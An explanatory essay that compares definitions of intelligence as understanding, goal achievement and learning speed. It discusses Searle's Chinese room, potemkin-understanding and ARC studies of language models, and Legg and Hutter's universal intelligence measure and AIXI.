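# Defining intelligence as understanding, goal achievement or fast learning, and whether it has a single level

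## Three things people mean by intelligence

Intelligence usually means the mental capacities that a person or an animal, and perhaps a machine, uses to make sense of its surroundings, solve problems and learn. Psychologists have tried to measure it for more than a century, and computer scientists have tried to reproduce it since soon after the first computers, but neither field has a standard definition. One definition that is more widely accepted than most comes from a statement of 25 conclusions about human intelligence, which the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted and 52 academics signed. The *Wall Street Journal* printed it on 13 December 1994. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that shows in reasoning, planning, solving problems and thinking abstractly, and in the ability to "comprehend complex ideas,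 learn quickly and learn from experience".

Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign, gave them no chance to revise the text, and received 100 replies before the newspaper's deadline. Of the 48 who declined, only seven said the statement did not represent the mainstream, though four rejected the concept of general intelligence as useless. Much of the list concerns average IQ differences between racial groups. Scientists now widely regard its suggestion that genes may partly explain these differences as discredited, but the definition of intelligence does not depend on that suggestion.

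The definition lists comprehending, solving and learning together, as if they were aspects of one thing, but they are different capacities, and a tester would have to check each in a different way. In people they do tend to occur together. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a general factor, or g.

Understanding is a grasp of what something means or how it works. A test for it is whether a person or system can use an idea correctly in a case that memorised answers do not cover. *What is Intelligence?*, an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares this to testing a student's grasp of a mathematical concept with problems that require the concept but don't match any from the lessons.

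Goal achievement is how well an agent, meaning anything that acts, gets the outcomes it aims for, and in how many different environments. Insight, habit and trying every option count equally if they work.

Learning speed is how much new skill an agent gains per unit of experience. The unit may be examples, actions or hours, and a claim about learning speed has no definite meaning without one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, makes a related complaint about the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of intelligence as the ability to understand and learn well. Scientists have no settled definition of understanding, and "learn well" can mean one thing for a person and another for a machine.

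### Seventy definitions

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter list every definition they could find: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Twelve of the 18 definitions in the first group mention understanding or comprehension, and none contains the word "goal". Half of the AI researchers' definitions mention goals, and none mentions understanding. Learning appears in all three groups. The psychologist H. Woodrow, for example, defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". E. Boring's definition, that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, doesn't help anyone decide whether the same tests suit a machine.

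Legg and Hutter nonetheless see strong similarities among the definitions. In their reading, the definitions repeatedly treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent dealing with an environment, relate it to success at a goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. From this they build their own definition, the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also turned into a mathematical formula. The definition doesn't name learning or understanding, but they consider both "implicit" because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments.

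Success doesn't prove that an agent understands, because understanding may be only one way to succeed. A route planner that checks every possible route will find the shortest one, but most people would hesitate to say that it understands roads. Legg and Hutter can reply that their definition requires success in a "wide" range of environments. Checking every option works for a small map and fails almost everywhere else, so an agent that succeeds across very many environments is unlikely to be relying on brute force or stored answers. This reply defends the definition well, but it is weaker for any actual test, which samples only a few environments and doesn't show how the agent succeeded in them.

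Definitions that differ this much might be competing descriptions of one thing or accurate descriptions of several. Chen compares them to the many definitions of probability that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap examined around 1950. Carnap concluded that people were using the word for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the relative frequency of an event in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. Disputes about probability made no progress until each side said which concept it meant. Chen does not think intelligence has to be divided in the same way. After comparing six definitions, Chen argues for a single one, the ability to predict the future accurately together with the ability to benefit from the predictions. But even this definition joins two abilities, and an agent could predict well without being good at benefiting from its predictions.

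### Skill and the capacity to acquire skill

A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, so it has a skill, in the sense of good performance on a particular kind of task. But it can't improve that skill or acquire another. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang bases his definition on this difference between having a skill and being able to acquire one. He considers an information-processing system intelligent to the extent that it can adapt to its surroundings while working with "insufficient knowledge and resources".

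In Wang's definition, knowledge is insufficient when the system knows no procedure that solves the problem perfectly. Resources are insufficient when the system knows such a procedure but can't run it, usually for lack of time. These conditions require the system to have finite speed and memory, to work in real time (new tasks can arrive at any moment, and answers lose value the later they come), and to be open to tasks of any content. The system adapts by using past experience to predict the future and by dividing its limited time and memory among unlimited demands. Wang counts a sensible adjustment to past experience as adaptation even if the system fails because the future turns out to be very different.

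For Wang, then, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", however great that ability is. He calls this instinct in animals and computation in computers. He adds that instinct often works better, because where the surroundings hardly change, a fixed procedure is simpler and uses fewer resources than a system that keeps revising itself. In *Types of intelligence*, a section of his online book, Wang therefore uses "skill" or "expertise" for the ability to solve problems in a particular domain, and "intelligence" for the general capacity by which a system acquires its skills.

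People rarely need the distinction in everyday life. Wang's explanation is that humans start with much the same innate problem-solving abilities, so a better problem-solver must be a better learner, and an IQ test measures learning indirectly. "Must" is too strong, since people also differ in schooling and practice. For his purpose, it is enough that a score is evidence about learning only when the test-takers had comparable chances to prepare. This is sometimes roughly true when comparing people, but not when one test-taker is a machine that was built or trained to do well on that test and can do nothing else.

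A drawback of Wang's usage is that much of what people admire in an expert does not count as intelligence. A peer-reviewed reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly to stay closer to how people speak of animals and human experts.

Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction, but in a different place. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) find the 1994 definition unsatisfactory because it lists examples of mental abilities without a concept that unites them. They define intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceiving and thinking. For an artificial system, they keep the wording but replace perception and thought with computational algorithms. "Maximal" means the best the person can do, rather than what they do on an ordinary day. "Novel" means that the test-taker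 has never met the task and ideally does not even know what type of question to expect. They call success that comes from instruction or practice within a domain "achievement", and exceptional performance after long practice "expertise". A law graduate who passes the bar examination has therefore shown achievement, because everyone who sits it has studied for it.

Their best illustration is memory for digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Gignac and Szodorai recount that two college students practised for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82, and one of them went on to 106 after another 350 hours. Such gains barely spread to other tasks, even though they look like a tenfold improvement in a basic mental ability. In a separate study, training on digits did not lengthen people's memory span for letters, and training with digits on a screen did not carry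 over to digits read aloud. The score of 106 accurately measures that student's skill at recalling digits, but it is a very poor guide to how the student would cope with something new.

Wang and the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai agree that a high score on a practised task is poor evidence of intelligence, but they disagree about what intelligence is. A system that solves unfamiliar puzzles at the first attempt and is unchanged afterwards is intelligent by Gignac and Szodorai's definition, because it reached novel goals, but it looks more like a very elaborate instinct by Wang's. Gignac and Szodorai explicitly treat learning as one ability among many. They point to tests in which it plays almost no part, such as judging which of two briefly shown lines is longer. People who can do this after a shorter glimpse also tend to do better at complex mental tasks. The distinction between skill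 and something deeper therefore does not by itself settle whether the deeper thing is learning or the ability to handle novelty.

### Three sailors

Ordinary people can be strong in one of these capacities and weak in another, as an invented example illustrates. Marta took up sailing this spring and learns quickly. Joe has raced around the same bay for thirty years. Ines lectures on the physics of sails and can explain why a boat stalls, but she is clumsy on the water. Suppose a club times each of them around the home bay, asks them to predict how boats with unfamiliar sails will behave, and then gives each of them ten hours in a type of boat that none of them has sailed.

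| Sailor | Lap of the home bay | Correct predictions, out of 20 | Minutes cut from lap time in the new boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 48 min | 7 | 21 |
| Joe | 26 min | 11 | 8 |
| Ines | 63 min | 18 | 5 |

Joe leads in goal achievement, Ines in understanding and Marta in learning speed. None of the columns is a mistaken version of another.

Small changes to the test also change the order. Marta makes 400 turns in her ten hours and Joe makes 100, so she improves more than twice as fast per hour, even though she gains only about five minutes per hundred turns and he gains eight. If the club moves the race to a coast with unfamiliar tides, Joe may lose his lead there too, because some of what he knows applies only to one bay. To name the best sailor of the three, the club must decide how many minutes on the water a correct prediction is worth. That depends on whether the club wants a racer,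 a teacher or a promising junior, not on any fact about sailing.

### Language models, benchmarks and when learning happens

Much of the current debate about machine intelligence concerns language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues, and can use this ability to answer questions, write programs or hold a conversation. Its developers train it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Amii stresses that such a model produces sentences that were not in its training text, so it does more than memorise. Producing new sentences is not enough to show understanding, however, because understanding requires correct use and a new sentence can still be wrong.

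Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, for example, consists of programming problems, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of a described scene. The score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during the test. Gignac and Szodorai note that developers run the same test under different settings, which can change the results considerably, whereas psychologists give an IQ test the same way to everyone.

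Gignac and Szodorai put more weight on a second difference, prior exposure to the test questions. Publishers of intelligence tests restrict access to the questions because practice distorts the results. When people retook a well-known 36-question reasoning test at intervals of about 45 days, they gained roughly two correct answers each time, and later studies attributed such gains to familiarity and test-taking strategy, not better reasoning. AI developers, however, have often trained systems on the same kinds of questions later used to test them. Even when developers try to avoid this, test questions can enter the training text by accident, which is called data leakage. For that reason, Gignac and Szodorai judged in early 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, with much less evidence of intelligence. Newer systems have since replaced the ones they judged, but the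 difficulty remains, because whether a task is new depends on everything the test-taker has met before. A psychologist can ask a person about earlier practice, but checking what a model has seen means searching training text that covers a large part of the internet, and outsiders seldom have access to it.

The word "learning" also covers two different processes in these systems. In the usual machine learning arrangement, as Wang describes it, a learning algorithm uses training data to produce a finished model, which then does the work, so all the learning happens before the test. But a language model can also learn during a test. If it is given five sentences of an invented language with their translations, it may translate a sixth correctly, although its parameters have not changed. It has learned this only from the text in front of it, which must fit within a limit called the context window.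 Gignac and Szodorai compare this window to human short-term memory. Once the text is gone, the model loses what it learned, unless the harness has saved notes.

A claim about how fast a model learns must therefore name the phase as well as the unit. The same model may need more text in training than anyone could read in many lifetimes and then pick up a new rule from a handful of examples. Critics who call it a slow learner and admirers who call it a fast one can both be right, because the critics are counting words of training text and the admirers are counting examples in the test. The same problem arises in a milder form with people, since an adult who catches on at once brings decades of earlier experience to the task.

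### From separate capacities to a single level

Each of these capacities also varies between domains, which are groups of tasks that draw on similar knowledge or abilities. Joe's thirty years in the bay, for example, haven't improved his arithmetic. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against linear models of intelligence and expect this variation to be much more extreme in machines. They predict that AI will combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, a pattern unlike the familiar human mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

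Claims about AI nevertheless tend to assume a single scale with a human level on it. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means a machine about as capable as people across most mental tasks, and whether a given system qualifies depends heavily on what the definition counts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a simplified claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, against several families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions that compare a system with the range of human abilities did not support it, nor did those based on efficiency in acquiring new skills, the approach of the AI researcher François Chollet. Aguilera Briones describes three prominent attempts to define the term as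 "three quantities". One person did the scoring and nobody has yet repeated it, so the individual verdicts are provisional, but it is plain from the definitions' wording that they measure different things.

Wang points out that how far intelligence can rise also depends on the definition. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can keep moving further beyond the human level as long as engineers keep adding problems to the set. If it is a set of principles for coping with too little knowledge and time, a machine that follows them may solve more problems than people do, but a higher kind of intelligence need not exist. Anyone who places a machine above or below the human level has already chosen a definition, usually without saying so. If understanding, goal achievement and learning speed can vary independently, and each also varies by domain, it is unclear what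 an overall level of intelligence would mean.

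## Searle's Chinese room and tests of understanding in language models

Giving someone an unfamiliar problem tests understanding only if a good answer is evidence that they grasp what the problem means. The philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains and Programs* that even perfect answers would not show that a computer program understands, because running a program is never by itself sufficient for "intentionality", the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something.

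Searle's examples were programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail. Searle objected to "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind, but not to "weak AI", which treats programs like Schank's as tools for studying the mind.

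### The argument and two replies

Searle imagines that he is shut in a room with sheets of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He identifies the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes other characters back. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a Chinese reader, yet he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. The argument runs as follows:

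1. If strong AI is true, anything that runs the right program for Chinese thereby understands Chinese.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could run any such program by hand.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding, and strong AI is false.

Premise 2 is true only in principle. A modest language model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 54 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word, which would take a person about 1,700 years at one per second. This weakens the support for premise 3, because that support depends on picturing the scene. Nobody can picture so much work accurately, and imagining a man with a rulebook and some paper is a poor substitute.

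Searle accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines. He holds that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and that a program doesn't acquire them just by running. He compares a program that simulates thought to one that simulates a rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet. His opponents answer that some simulations are the real thing. A simulated calculation, for example, gives a real sum. Much of the dispute is about whether a simulation of understanding would also be the real thing.

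The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its defenders concede that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

This answer doesn't justify the step from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing that the man's brain is running understands", which a defender of the systems reply rejects. Suppose the man says no when asked in English whether he likes tea, but the memorised rules produce a yes when he is asked in Chinese. The defender will say that the Chinese answers express the views of a second mind, which the man hosts without knowing it. Searle finds this absurd, but neither he nor the defender has an independent test that would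 settle the question.

The robot reply holds that the room lacks contact with the world. If the program controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols for hamburgers would have some connection with hamburgers. Searle replies that this already gives up strong AI, because it admits that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He adds that the man could sit inside the robot without knowing that some of the characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends move the arms. The first point is fair, but conceding it loses little for someone who cares whether machines can understand rather than whether programs alone can. The second has the same gap as his answer to the systems reply.

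### A machine that looks everything up

A year later the philosopher Ned Block made a narrower point by describing a machine whose programmers write down every sensible conversation lasting up to, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. For that hour it would converse as well as any person, though it only looks up stored lines.

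Searle's argument is meant to rule out all programs, however they work, and it relies on an intuition about the man in the room. Block's argument rules out only one particular way of producing answers. Under his argument, another program with exactly the same behaviour might be intelligent, because it might work its answers out. Block's machine, unlike Searle's room, shows that identical behaviour can come from a process that hardly anyone would call intelligent. If so, judging whether a system is intelligent requires taking some account of how it produces its answers.

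Nobody could build the table, because a speaker with 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns has 10^90 possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system that handles many more cases than it could have stored must therefore be computing something. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that people who think language models use only superficial statistics are in effect treating them as approximations of Block's machine. That view can be tested, because a system that relies on stored answers or shallow patterns should fail on questions that depart from them.

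### Defining a concept and using it

A short exam can reveal whether a student understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake.

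Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant text as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people might hold. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any *f* in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of them must be *c*. A good exam contains a keystone. But a language model's interpretation may lie outside *H*, so it can agree with *c* on the whole keystone and differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. Exams written for people are therefore reliable tests of models only if every kind of mistake models make is one that people also make.

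To look for such cases, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted each concept, produce an example to order, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. About 28% of its judgements of examples were wrong, published as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than a coin toss. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

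Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to incoherence. They asked models for an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, whether it was an example of that concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement between the two answers and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the average model at editing examples and only marginally better at producing them, so a model's answers can be consistent even when it misuses a concept.

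The study's main weakness is that it had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues describe the models' failures as ones that nobody who understood the concept would make, but most teachers have met students who can recite a definition and can't apply it. They also considered whether a definition alone is too weak a test of understanding, and added correct judgements of examples to the entry requirement. This improved later performance only modestly. The results are good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to what these models could do, but without human error rates on the same questions, they are weaker evidence that the models misunderstand in ways that people never do.

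### Right answers from unintended rules

In ARC puzzles, a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Researchers can use these puzzles to examine how a system reaches a right answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 simple puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models for the finished grid and the rule in words, then compared the models' rules with the ones the puzzles' designers intended.

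In one puzzle, presented as text with numbers standing for colours, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the numbers that occurred least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest. This rule fit the examples and gave the right answer, but it depended on the order of numbers that were only arbitrary codes for colours.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
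|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| Humans | 73.0% | about 7% |

o3 was slightly ahead of the human participants on correct grids, but it appears to have given unintended or wrong rules for a larger share of them. The exact difference is unknown because the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human share would have been about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, so the difference is probably real.

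Another complication is that people saw pictures, while the models in the table received numbers, and the order of numbers is a reasonable pattern to notice. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given numbers would take the same shortcuts, but they point out that earlier commentators took high scores on this format as a sign of humanlike abstraction. An unintended rule still fits the examples, and it causes errors only later, when it and the intended rule give different answers.

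Scores can also underestimate understanding. When the same models received the puzzles as pictures, o3 produced correct grids for only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often found the rule but failed to apply it, partly because the models had trouble reading a grid's size from an image.

### Later tests on 2026 models

No one seems to have published an exact repeat of either study on 2026 models, but some newer work comes close. In *PotARCin* (2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell applied the potemkin idea to ARC puzzles. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to use each puzzle's rule in five ways: write it as a computer program, sort valid from invalid pairs of grids, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public puzzles on the usual test, but passed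 all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 newly made puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

Much of this drop comes from requiring a solver to pass several tests. A solver with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all of them only 44% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and checked it five more times, either on five different uses of the rule or on the same use each time. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials with different uses and in 20.2% with the same use. Testing different uses does reveal some additional failures, but most of the failures on these puzzles look like ordinary unreliability.

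They also report that when a model had written a correct program for a rule but then gave a wrong answer on another use of the rule, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. They count this as direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. The low figure is almost inevitable, though, since a wrong answer can hardly agree with a fully correct program. The models also did each task in a fresh conversation, without their program in front of them. The result still shows that being able to write the rule down didn't guarantee being able to apply it. Again there is no human baseline, because team members attempted only the usual task, and only on the new puzzles.

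Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found similar inconsistency within a single use. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to models whose parameters are public. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles and all ten for 23%. Someone who has found a simple rule should seldom fail on the next grid, though careless errors would also lower a score that requires solving all ten.

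*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a small test outside grid puzzles, with 15 trials using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experimenters were most worried that models would state the right physics in words and then calculate with the wrong physics, but they found no such case in 45 numerical predictions. However, Claude Opus 4.7 twice stated a rule correctly, then dropped or distorted it when rewriting it for use. The gap between stating and using a rule therefore persists in 2026 models, but its size depends heavily on the task, and 15 trials are too few to rule out a rare failure.

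### Form, meaning and the octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a reason to expect such gaps. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. A model trained only to predict text is given only the form, so it has nothing from which to learn the other half of the relation.

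Their illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is facing a bear and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and doesn't know what the words refer to.

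This argument is about what a system learns from, whereas Searle's is about programs in general. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning if its training data also included some connection to the world, such as pictures. Searle's answer to the robot reply would rule out even that. Many current models learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to them in its original form.

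Other replies defend learning from text alone. One is that the meaning of many words consists largely in their relations to other words. Physicists, for example, have never seen a quark, and they explain the word by its place in a theory. Another is that text contains information about the world that produced it. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. They could tell from the model's internal activity which squares each player held. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to suit that board.

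The octopus story has turned out to be a poor forecast of how language models behave, because the octopus had only the islanders' messages, while language models have been trained on a vast amount of writing about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can still argue that a model that reconstructs an Othello board has learned structure and not anyone's communicative intent. That is true if we accept their definition of meaning, but it doesn't explain why a system with the right structure should fail any particular test.

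### What researchers find inside models

The Othello experiment belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. Block's machine is a reason to look for this kind of evidence. Beckmann and Queloz use such evidence to argue that language models have at least some understanding, which they take to be a grasp of how things are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding.

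Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to images of it. To check that this pattern affected the model's answers, they set it to ten times its usual maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts and tracks changes, roughly as the Othello model did with its board.

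Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a rule that connects them. Evidence of this in neural networks comes from "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a small network trained to add numbers on a scale that wraps round like a clock. It had learned to represent the numbers as rotations and combine the angles, a method that also works for sums outside its training examples. A lookup table could give the same answers to the sums it contained without any comparable internal method.

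According to Beckmann and Queloz, models have sophisticated mechanisms alongside memorised passages and crude rules of thumb, and any of these may produce a particular answer. This would explain potemkin results rather well, since a model could repeat a textbook definition from memory but rely on a much weaker mechanism to complete the poem.

Finding a suitable structure is therefore not enough, as Mondorf and colleagues' results illustrate. In 73% of comparisons, Qwen3.5-27B represented two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring an object, more similarly than two that required different operations. Chance would give 50%. Yet the model solved all ten grids for fewer than a quarter of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the model relies on this organisation when it answers. The bridge experiment is stronger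 in this respect, because the researchers changed the pattern and observed the effect.

None of this would persuade Searle, who could say that a causal structure inside a program is still just part of the program. But it does answer the claim that all language models must be huge lookup tables.

### Prediction as a measure of understanding

If neither a definition nor a single right answer is reliable evidence of understanding, prediction might be a better measure. Chen defines intelligence, rather than understanding, as accurate prediction plus the ability to benefit from it. But prediction is also appealing as a test of understanding because it can mean the same thing for a person and a machine, and an examiner can score it. Theorists who favour prediction also argue that a system needs some internal representation of the world to predict accurately.

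Judging understanding by accuracy alone gives the wrong answer in simple cases. Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years without knowing why eclipses happen. They could not have worked out from their records what would change if the Moon were further away. The problem is sharper for language models, because they are trained to predict text. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found that even small language models beat people at guessing the next word or part of a word, and few would conclude that those models understood the texts better. Block's table would also predict a reasonable continuation of any conversation in its range.

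Chen's added requirement of benefit doesn't help much here, because an eclipse table was useful to a Babylonian court. A better fix is to count only predictions about unfamiliar cases or changed conditions. In the sailing example, Ines's 18 correct predictions were a sign of understanding because the sails were unfamiliar. Predictions about changed conditions are good evidence for the same reason, since a stored regularity may no longer hold. Prediction then becomes a useful test of understanding, but mainly because of the restriction. The test also has to include tasks such as repairing an example or writing a poem, because a system might predict well and still fail at them.

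This suggests that, in any sense a test can measure, saying a system understands a rule means expecting it to succeed with other examples, in other uses and under altered conditions. That is a broader claim than any single score can support. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on the usual ARC puzzles, but Gemini passed all five further uses on 58% of them and Claude on 38%. Because no test can cover every case, evidence from inside a model also matters, since a known mechanism gives a reason to expect success or failure in the untested cases.

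Searle used "understanding" to mean something a program could lack even if its performance generalised perfectly. This property may be real, but it would not affect anything the program did, so it can't help rank machines by ability. Understanding that can be tested comes in degrees and may extend in only one direction. A claim that a model understands haiku is incomplete until it specifies whether the model can recognise, write or repair them, and how often it fails.

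## Legg and Hutter's measure of goal achievement

A measure of results alone can avoid the question of what a system understands. Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* they turn this definition into a formula that gives any agent a number between 0 and 1. They wanted to compare people, dogs, robots and chess programs on the same scale, whatever goes on inside them. The formula is precise enough for critics to prove things about it, and some of the most damaging proofs are in a paper Hutter co-wrote.

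### The formula term by term

In this framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the player wins a dollar for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time, but if they are biased, a player who keeps track of the results may do better by changing the guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because dogs and many machines can't understand an explanation of a goal, but a trainer can reward them for the right behaviour.

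The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent π collects in an environment μ, averaged over chance events. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another earns 0.2 per turn for 80 turns as it explores and 1.0 per turn after that. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a deadline, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment's rewards then determine how much early success counts relative to late success.

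The set E contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, including ones with random events. Legg and Hutter argue that this is broad enough to cover the physical world, since no known physical law is impossible to compute.

E is infinite, so its members can't all have the same weight, because any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give each environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)). K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of π is therefore

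Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want the score to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next, an answer an examiner would mark wrong. A preference for simple explanations raises an agent's average score only if simple environments count for more.

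A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter describe one that is very hard to predict but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the environment, not to strategies for winning in it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and success in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal is questionable because Occam's razor is advice for an agent that has to guess which environment it is in, while giving simple environments more weight in a score is a decision about which successes matter. Someone who cares about medicine or diplomacy could reasonably decide differently. But some unequal weighting is unavoidable, and it also means that the measure is not subject to the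 No Free Lunch theorem, by which all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by comparing a few agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because chess is a single environment with a fairly long program and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A very basic learner, which just records what reward followed each action, scores higher than either because it can use simple patterns in a great many environments.

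A learner that plans two steps ahead scores higher still. In one test environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times the reward it would get for resting on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom unless it climbs by accident. These comparisons are plausible, but they depend on informal arguments about very simple agents. Legg and Hutter say that more complex agents are usually hard to rank by theory, and they don't know how a person would score. They suggest that people may not do much better than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

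### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gets the highest possible score. On each turn it considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far. It gives each one a probability, which starts from 2^(−K) and rises or falls with how well that environment predicted the observations. It then finds the plan with the highest expected total reward and takes its first action.

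Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 4 bits long. Their starting weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. If the first observation rules out the first environment and fits the other two equally well, AIXI treats the second as four times as likely as the third. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action whenever the information is likely to bring enough reward later, so it doesn't need a separate rule for exploring.

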